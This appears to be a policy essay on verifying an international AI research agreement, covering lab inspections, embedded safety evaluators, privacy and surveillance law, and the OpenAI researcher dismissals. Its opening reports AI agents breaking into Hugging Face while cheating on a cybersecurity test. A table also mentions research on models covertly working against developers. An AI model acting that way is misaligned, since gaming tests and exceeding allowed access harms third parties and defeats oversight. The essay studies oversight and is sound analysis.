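Searching the data with AI may also be harder than the essay implies. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Three researchers from METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI's invitation, and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, as Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Permanent inspectors would have more time to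 check than the researchers, who had only six days on site. But the case also shows how easily records can be incomplete. According to Reuters, the researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had pointed out gaps.

Whole-lab inspection would also need many people who could recognize an important new training method. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The companies under inspection would be the obvious next employers for qualified inspectors, who might be reluctant to accuse a company they hoped to work for.

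### Would inspectors learn more than spies already can?

One likely objection, according to an AI Frontiers essay, is that whole-lab inspection would give each country the other's trade secrets. The essay responds that both countries can already steal many of them. A government could bribe or coerce employees, exploit flaws in networking software, or hide spyware in hardware before a company bought it. If most secrets are going to leak anyway, the essay argues, governments don't need to wait for technology that lets inspectors check research without seeing it.

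Part of this is well founded. Scher also thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand well-resourced state attackers, and he describes algorithmic secrets as small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. But the essay doesn't estimate how much either country has stolen, and being able to steal secrets doesn't mean that either country has them.

An inspector would have the whole archive, an index to it and the right to ask questions, and the company could not cut off this access without breaking the agreement. A spy usually gets fragments, such as a folder of code without the failed experiments that would explain it. She can't ask staff what a function does, and each new theft risks exposing her. The company can cut off her access by fixing the flaw she used, changing its passwords or dismissing her source. An inspector's read-only access to code might also reveal security flaws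 that a government could later use to steal the models.

The number of recipients also matters, because only a few intelligence services could break into a leading AI company, while a verification authority might employ people from many countries. The essay's argument concerns trade secrets, so it does not justify letting a foreign official read employees' private messages. A government might be able to steal those messages too, but it would never have been interested in most of the employees.

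The claim that inspection would hardly change what leaks also conflicts with the reason for having inspectors. If spies could already see nearly everything, each government would know what the other's companies were researching, and inspectors would add little. Inspectors are useful because they could look everywhere and report that they had found no prohibited project, which a spy with fragments could not do. But that access would also reveal much more than theft does, so the claim gets weaker as the assurance gets stronger.

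Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared outside evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. The companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate the danger, but they had chosen the organizations these evaluators came from.

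AI Frontiers compares its proposal to American and Russian inspectors counting warheads at each other's bases. Work logs and code would reveal much more than those counts did, because they would show the equivalent of a warhead's design. Under the START treaties, the host could cover the warheads, so inspectors learned how many a missile carried without seeing their design.

The essay is still persuasive on one point, that imperfect privacy technology need not rule out an agreement. Two frightened governments might prefer losing some secrets to an unrestrained race, especially if neither could legally use the new methods it discovered. They could reduce the losses with ordinary rules, such as reading rooms, bans on copying and a waiting period before inspectors could join an AI company. According to the essay, the two countries could develop more sophisticated verification in the meantime.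 Their main risk would be the agreement collapsing, since each side would keep what its inspectors had learned.

### What AI companies let embedded evaluators see

The closest current practice is embedded evaluation, in which an outside assessor works inside an AI company. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, promised "access comparable to an employee's", which would let evaluators watch models develop during training, follow decisions about releasing them and speak directly to staff. Evaluators could also report incidents and check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments.

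Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It will pay for Accenture's work at first, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

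The same day, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has had a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, as Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic was also negotiating with METR, which would use its own funds. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

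On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the company's terms and the assessors' announcements, many of which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
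| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | METR sets priorities within the agreed run and access; a broader study of monitoring depends on further negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behavior | Six weeks on site, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
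| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI promised the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But none of the four assessors will receive OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI controls which employees they can speak to. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, WXPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

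Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors but concluded in late November that the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. He pointed out that none of the projects would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat. Their criticism seems fair if "employee-like" access means the access an ordinary researcher has, since few researchers could do their jobs without the company's chat system.

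OpenAI can withhold information even on the approved subjects. Mother Jones reported that Apollo had accepted technical infeasibility, security risks and the protection of intellectual property as grounds for doing so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

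The last two rules would be useful in a research agreement. If an inspector could report that a company had refused to confirm an employee's account, other governments would have a reason to press for more evidence. The rule on unapproved employees would be dangerous, because the person most likely to expose a prohibited project might be someone the company would never approve.

Publication has caused similar disputes. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some of the talks. The company said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but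 that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports and would let evaluators disclose major redactions.

METR and Redwood did not have that freedom in their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently reveal that it had. In their separate report on the Hugging Face attack, they acknowledged considering whether harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents. They stood by their findings, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would not face the same pressure.

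Companies do need some time before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems first. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. For a suspected violation of a research agreement, it would give the company time to remove evidence, so the authority should preserve the records before disclosing what it has found.

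*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for escalating concerns. It also says evaluators should have the same access as company staff doing similar work, under terms both sides set in advance. An international agreement would need to fix such terms before the first inspection. American companies have bargained hard with evaluators they chose themselves, and would presumably resist inspectors from China much more.

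### Nuclear plants, missile factories and chemical sites

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have the kind of access that the AI companies promised. Federal rules require plant operators to give them the same immediate access as a regular employee, once they have met security and radiation safety requirements. Staff are not allowed to warn each other that an inspector has arrived. Yet in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's lid. The damage had grown for years, and the plant's resident inspectors had not recognized the signs.

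The inspectors at Votkinsk had far less access. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside this Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked every departing truck for banned SS-20 missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, and one of its stages looked much like a stage of the SS-20. The Americans therefore measured large vehicles and X-rayed missile containers, but had no right to inspect the production halls.

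This protected the factory's secrets because a missile is large and has to leave by road or rail, but a training method can leave an AI company in someone's head. The closest equivalent to the factory gate is a large computing cluster, where researchers must eventually test whether a method works at scale. Scher proposes inspecting there, by reviewing the code for training runs on monitored clusters. This could reveal less about a company's everyday work than reading laptops would, but it would miss experiments small enough to run elsewhere.

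The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise for more suspicious cases. Any member state can request a short-notice challenge inspection anywhere in another member state. Scher notes that the inspected state has no right to refuse, although no state has yet used the procedure. The inspected state can still limit what inspectors see, under rules for "managed access". It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, restrict chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present, or ask inspectors to choose a random sample of rooms instead of entering all of them. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern another way.

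An AI company could similarly hide the names of its military customers, limit a code search to a yes-or-no answer, or let inspectors choose ten projects at random from a hundred. But managed access also lets the host log off its computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant could still examine the tanks and pipes, but most of the evidence at an AI company would be on its computers. The agreement would therefore have to let the company narrow a search without letting it log off the computers.

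## Legal limits, effects on staff and risks of misuse

A treaty could give inspectors the right to search an AI company's computers, but each country's own law would limit how they used that right. These laws usually let an employer monitor its own equipment more freely than a government could. Monitoring overseen by inspectors would involve both employers and governments, because a company would install the software, a government would require it, and a foreign official might read the results.

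### What American employers may record

The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally prohibits intercepting other people's messages but makes an exception when one party consents. Employers usually get that consent through a computer-use policy that new staff must accept. Another exception lets the provider of an email or chat service read messages stored on it, and for work accounts the provider is often the employer.

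States add their own rules, which Gelman and colleagues describe as a patchwork. Maine has one of the stricter laws, which the state lists as taking effect on July 29, 2026. It requires employers to tell staff about surveillance before it starts, repeat the notice in writing every year and tell applicants about it during interviews, according to the Maine State Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026). Employers cannot use audiovisual monitoring in an employee's home or car unless the job requires it, and employees may refuse to install monitoring apps on their own devices. The penalties are small, at $100 to $500 per violation, and employees cannot sue, according to JD Supra's *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance*.

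New York, Connecticut and Delaware mainly require employers to notify employees of monitoring. New York employers must also get each new employee to acknowledge the notice, according to Fisher Phillips' *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance*. Neither these three states nor Maine gives employees a right to refuse monitoring on a company laptop, so an AI company could probably install monitoring software in any of the four if it told its staff.

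Personal accounts have more protection. Gelman and colleagues note that Illinois prohibits employers from demanding access to them and from punishing employees who refuse. An authority that wanted to look for hidden research in personal accounts would need separate legal powers.

These laws were written for employers and may not cover inspectors. Vorys' *Workplace Electronic Monitoring Becomes a “Maine” Issue for Employers* says that Maine's act applies to both public and private employers. But the act defines surveillance as monitoring by an employer, so it might not restrict an inspector who collected records directly.

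### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

In the European Union, employers must do more than notify staff of monitoring. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires them to have a legal basis for processing personal data. Consent is rarely valid, because few employees can freely refuse their boss. Employers more often rely on their "legitimate interests", which requires them to show that the monitoring is necessary for a real purpose and that this purpose outweighs the harm to employees. They must also collect no more data than the purpose requires and delete the data when that purpose ends.

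*Bărbulescu v. Romania* shows how judges weigh these interests. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week. It then confronted him with a 45-page transcript, which included messages to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for personal internet use.

In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. It set out what national courts should examine in such cases:

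- whether the employer gave clear notice before the monitoring began;
- how much it monitored, and whether it read the content of messages or only recorded that someone had sent them;
- what reasons it had, with stronger reasons needed for reading content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what the monitoring led to for the employee;
- what safeguards the employee had.

The court applied the European Convention on Human Rights, not the GDPR, but the two require similar judgments. Recording code changes and experiment submissions would have a good chance of passing if the employer gave notice and the agreement explained why the records were needed. Recording every keystroke would be much harder to defend, because server records already show most of the same work.

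France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, reached a similar conclusion in December 2024, when it fined a property company €40,000 for using software that took regular screenshots of employees' computers and counted time without keyboard or mouse activity as idle. The CNIL objected that screenshots could capture private messages and passwords, and that someone away from the keyboard might be in a meeting. Gelman and colleagues describe a much larger fine, about €35.3 million, against the clothing chain H&M, whose managers in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' health and family problems. The notes came to light after an accidental exposure on a network drive, much like Meta's.

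A treaty would change the legal basis for monitoring. The GDPR allows processing that is necessary to meet a legal obligation, so companies would no longer have to justify the monitoring by their own interests. Lawmakers would instead have to set out the obligation in EU or national law and show that it is proportionate to its aim. Sending records to a verification authority outside the EU would need further legal grounds.

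The EU's AI Act adds duties for automated analysis. It treats AI as high-risk when employers use it to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior, and a classifier that linked flags to named researchers would probably fall into this category. The employer would have to inform workers and their representatives before using it, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties apply from December 2, 2027, after lawmakers postponed them in 2026. Since February 2025, the act has also banned employers from using AI to infer emotions from workers' faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The act partly exempts international organizations that cooperate with the EU on law enforcement, so it is unclear how far it would bind the verification authority.

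### Chinese researchers

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets employers process staff data without consent when this is necessary to manage staff under lawfully adopted workplace rules or a collective contract. Employers must have a clear purpose and collect only the data needed for it. As written, these conditions resemble the GDPR's.

The greater obstacle for foreign inspectors is that companies may not give personal data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without the Chinese government's approval. A treaty could provide that approval in advance, but American inspectors would still depend on the government honoring it. The law gives Chinese researchers less protection from their own government. It covers government agencies, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, which leads its enforcement, is part of the same state.

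### When a government requires the monitoring

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally restrict private employers, but it can apply when the government requires them to search their staff. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned federal rules on testing railroad crews for drugs and alcohol after accidents, the Supreme Court treated the tests as government searches even when a private railroad carried them out. By the same reasoning, monitoring required by federal law would probably count as a government search even if the company installed the software.

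The court still allowed the tests without a warrant or any suspicion of a particular worker, because their purpose was to prevent accidents. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it rejected a hospital program that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to police. Device monitoring could resemble either case. A government could describe it as a safety measure, but Scher suggests that penalties for restricted research might include prison. The safety argument would be weaker if every flag went to a prosecutor.

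The government could also argue that AI companies belong to a closely regulated industry. Businesses in such industries have less reason to expect privacy, so officials can inspect them without a warrant under three conditions set out in *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulations to work. The law must also limit inspectors' discretion well enough to substitute for a warrant, for example by restricting when they may inspect and what they may look for.

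The Supreme Court has kept this category small. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four such industries in its past decisions: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. The Court refused to add hotels and ruled that hotel owners must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for guest records before they can be punished for refusing it.

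If Congress accepted that AI research could cause a catastrophe, AI companies would have a weaker claim to privacy than hotels, because the court stressed that the four industries pose a clear danger to the public. But mining and firearms dealing already had detailed regulations when the court ruled on them, and frontier AI research in the United States has no comparable system yet. Congress would have to create one, and nobody can be sure how the court would treat it.

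### Warrants for chemical weapons inspectors

American law on chemical weapons inspections offers a more practical model. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the government must first ask a site's owner for consent, which the owner can refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses, the government needs a warrant, and the type of warrant depends on the type of inspection.

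An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection. The government has to show that the treaty covers the site and that it has proper grounds for selecting it, but it does not need to suspect the owner of anything. A challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime. The president can also refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention itself does not allow a country to refuse a challenge inspection for that reason.

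A research agreement could use the same two levels. Automated screening of code and experiments might run under an administrative warrant, while reading a researcher's full record would require probable cause. Courts do not set a percentage for probable cause, but it would be very hard to defend a search based on an initial flag alone, since only 8% of those flags were correct in the earlier example. A flag upheld by an independent second review would be stronger evidence.

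Some problems with device monitoring have no close equivalent at a chemical plant:

- **Duration.** An inspection ends, but the client would run every working day. American courts limit wiretap orders to 30 days at a time, and investigators must try to avoid recording irrelevant conversations. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of someone's phone location records, partly because long records reveal so much.
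- **Other people's consent.** A factory owner can let inspectors examine the owner's tanks. It is less clear that an AI company could consent on behalf of its researchers, or of a friend who emailed one of them.
- **Speech.** A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Inspectors would be reading ideas to decide whether someone was allowed to pursue them, which raises objections that testing a chemical does not.
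- **Compensation.** The 1998 act lets people sue the US government over harm caused by international inspectors. A researcher whose private messages leaked would need a similar right, especially if the inspector had legal immunity.

European governments would also face limits on bulk collection. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required independent authorization before a bulk interception program begins, supervision while it runs and independent review afterward. A verification authority could build all three safeguards into device monitoring, but the states being monitored would have to agree on who counted as independent.

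### How monitoring affects people at work

Lawful monitoring can still make people worse at their jobs or less willing to do them. A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, covering 94 samples and 23,461 participants, found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance. Monitored people reported more stress whatever form the monitoring took, though they viewed it more favorably when it was transparent and less invasive.

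The average effects are small. Another 2022 meta-analysis, by Rudolf Siegel and colleagues, used 70 samples and found these correlations with monitoring:

| Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Counterproductive behavior, such as theft or deliberately slow work | 0.09 |
| Performance | −0.01 |

If the monitored and unmonitored groups were the same size and their stress scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker reports more stress than an unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Many of the underlying studies are surveys, which cannot rule out that employers monitor workers more in jobs that are already stressful.

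Chase Thiel and colleagues tested whether monitoring itself leads people to break rules. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees, and those who were monitored reported taking more unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions more often and stealing more. The researchers then gave about 200 other employees tasks on which they could cheat, and the half who were told they would be monitored cheated more. The researchers concluded that monitored people felt less responsible for their behavior. The effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated.

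The experiment suggests that researchers might start evading the client in small ways, for example by moving ordinary conversations to their own phones. Even if each evasion were harmless, together they would make real violations harder to notice. The experiment doesn't show that monitoring would cause treaty violations, because cheating on a short task is very different from joining a secret AI project and risking prison.

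A 2024 study by Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek is closer to Scher's proposal because it tested automated monitoring. In four experiments with nearly 1,200 participants, they compared reactions to monitoring by AI and by a human. In two of the experiments, participants generated ideas, and those monitored by AI performed worse and criticized the monitoring more. In another, participants who imagined working in a call center resisted AI monitoring less when its purpose was to help them improve. Inspectors could not honestly tell researchers that their monitoring had this purpose. The experiments also suggest that researchers might find automated analysis more oppressive than human monitoring, though Scher favors it to protect their privacy.

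A field experiment published in 2012 suggests why privacy could matter for research. Ethan Bernstein hung curtains around some production lines at a Chinese phone factory so that managers could no longer see them easily. Output on those lines rose by 10% to 15%, partly because workers could try improvements without explaining them. The experiment covered assembly work, but AI researchers also try many ideas that look foolish at first, and they might try fewer if a classifier could flag any of them.

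None of these studies tested AI researchers, and most examined employers monitoring job performance. Treaty monitoring would not have to measure how fast anyone works, which might make it less stressful. But a false accusation could end a career, and a foreign government might learn of the accusation. The studies are a good reason to expect some harm to morale and creativity, but they don't show how large that harm would be at an AI company.

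### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Monitoring could discourage people from reporting violations. This worry became more concrete when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, although the company and the researchers disagree about the reason.

In September 2026, OpenAI's security staff were looking for the source of a leak about the design of Astra, the company's latest model. They asked Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI dismissed all three on October 1, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

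OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said each of them had violated policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

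The researchers deny leaking confidential information. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, said managers told him they were dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni told The Wall Street Journal that he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. They add that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

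OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and staff who work on safety can still mishandle secrets. But even if the dismissals were justified, the vague explanation leaves other employees unable to tell which conversations are safe. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC (2026). This evidence comes from people in a dispute with OpenAI, and nobody appears to have surveyed the remaining staff.

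Such fear would harm a research agreement, because employees often know things that are not in the records. Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on October 29. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), their letter cited a report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face attack. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

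Device monitoring could make whistleblowing more dangerous. If the employer could read the monitoring software's records, it could search for anyone who had contacted an inspector. Researchers who wanted to report a prohibited project would then have reason to use personal phones and disappearing messages, just as people hiding one would. Because Scher relies on whistleblowers to detect covert projects, monitoring that deterred them might weaken verification overall.

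Clear rules would help. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Anthropic has told staff that they should share information with METR, except for some categories such as model designs, The Wall Street Journal reported. An agreement would have to go further, since a model design that it prohibits might be what an employee needs to report. It could give every researcher a way to contact inspectors that the monitoring software does not record, and ban employers from asking who has used it. Existing law offers less protection than this. Since January 2026, California has protected some AI safety staff who report serious dangers, but mainly when they report to government authorities or within the company, and it is unclear whether reports to an international inspector would be covered.

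### Preventing misuse by governments

Scher warns that bad actors could use verification for political repression, suppression of legitimate research, surveillance overreach and security leakage. He asks for safeguards but does not design them. The safeguards below are inferred from other kinds of surveillance and inspection.

| Misuse | How it could happen | Possible safeguard | How a government could defeat it |
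|---|---|---|---|
| Political repression | Officials search researchers' messages for critics or union organizers | A fixed list of permitted questions, with both treaty parties approving any additions | Demand the same records from the employer under domestic law |
| Suppression of legitimate research | Officials stretch the definition of restricted research to stop work they dislike | Written reasons, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to outside scientists | Appoint loyal scientists or ignore their decisions |
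| Surveillance overreach | Police or tax agencies get access, or monitoring spreads to other professions | Independent audits of searches, and an expiry date for the monitoring law | Cut the auditors' budget and renew the law without a serious review |
| Security leakage | Spies or rival companies obtain research from the monitoring system | Early deletion, limited copies and compensation for companies that lose secrets | Refuse to investigate its own spies or pay for the damage |

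Requiring both parties to approve new searches would protect researchers more than most domestic surveillance laws do. If the verification authority held the records and any new search needed American and Chinese consent, neither government could search them for its critics without the other knowing. The other government would have some reason to object, to protect the system's reputation, but the two might agree to ignore each other's political searches. The protection would also be worth little if the same records remained on a company server that the government could already search. Systems that withhold raw records from the employer, or delete them early, would therefore protect researchers from their own government as well.

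American foreign-intelligence law shows what audits and expiry dates can achieve. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows agencies to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, but analysts may search the results only for approved purposes. According to a court opinion released in May 2023, the FBI had improperly searched the data about 278,000 times. Some of the searches concerned people arrested at protests and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Government lawyers and a special court uncovered the improper searches but did not prevent them. Because the law was due to expire, Congress had to debate it, and in April 2024 it renewed the law for two years with some new restrictions.

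Independent oversight can also disappear. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews US counterterrorism programs for their effects on privacy. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed three of its members, leaving too few to conduct much of its official business. An international auditor would be harder for one government to dismiss, but it could examine a country's monitoring system only while that country allowed it access.

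Another country can provide protected reporting channels, so they depend less on the government under suspicion. Scher suggests anonymous channels and offers of asylum that cover a whistleblower's family. He also points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial violations 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward might persuade an employee to report a political search as well as a secret AI project. Asylum would do little for a whistleblower whose government had taken away her passport. Large rewards might attract false reports, which inspectors would have to investigate without exposing innocent researchers.

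Suppression of legitimate research may be the hardest misuse to prove, because it can look like ordinary caution. Scher acknowledges that well-meaning officials could also harm unrestricted research by applying the rules badly. For example, a safety researcher who trains a small model to behave deceptively so that she can study how to detect deception might use methods that resemble restricted work. If officials delayed her project for a year, she might never learn whether they had a technical concern or disliked her conclusions. Published figures on refusals and delays, broken down by subject and employer, could reveal patterns that no single researcher could see. Governments would have to supply those figures, but the authority could check them against its own case files.

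Expiry dates create a problem for an agreement meant to last for decades. If the authority to monitor devices expired every five years unless renewed, a company could wait for it to expire before starting a prohibited project, and a government could threaten not to renew it to win other concessions. The agreement could reduce these risks by letting only the most intrusive powers, such as reading messages, expire while inspections of computing clusters continued. Countries would then have to justify the reading of researchers' messages every few years, but would not have to reopen the whole treaty.
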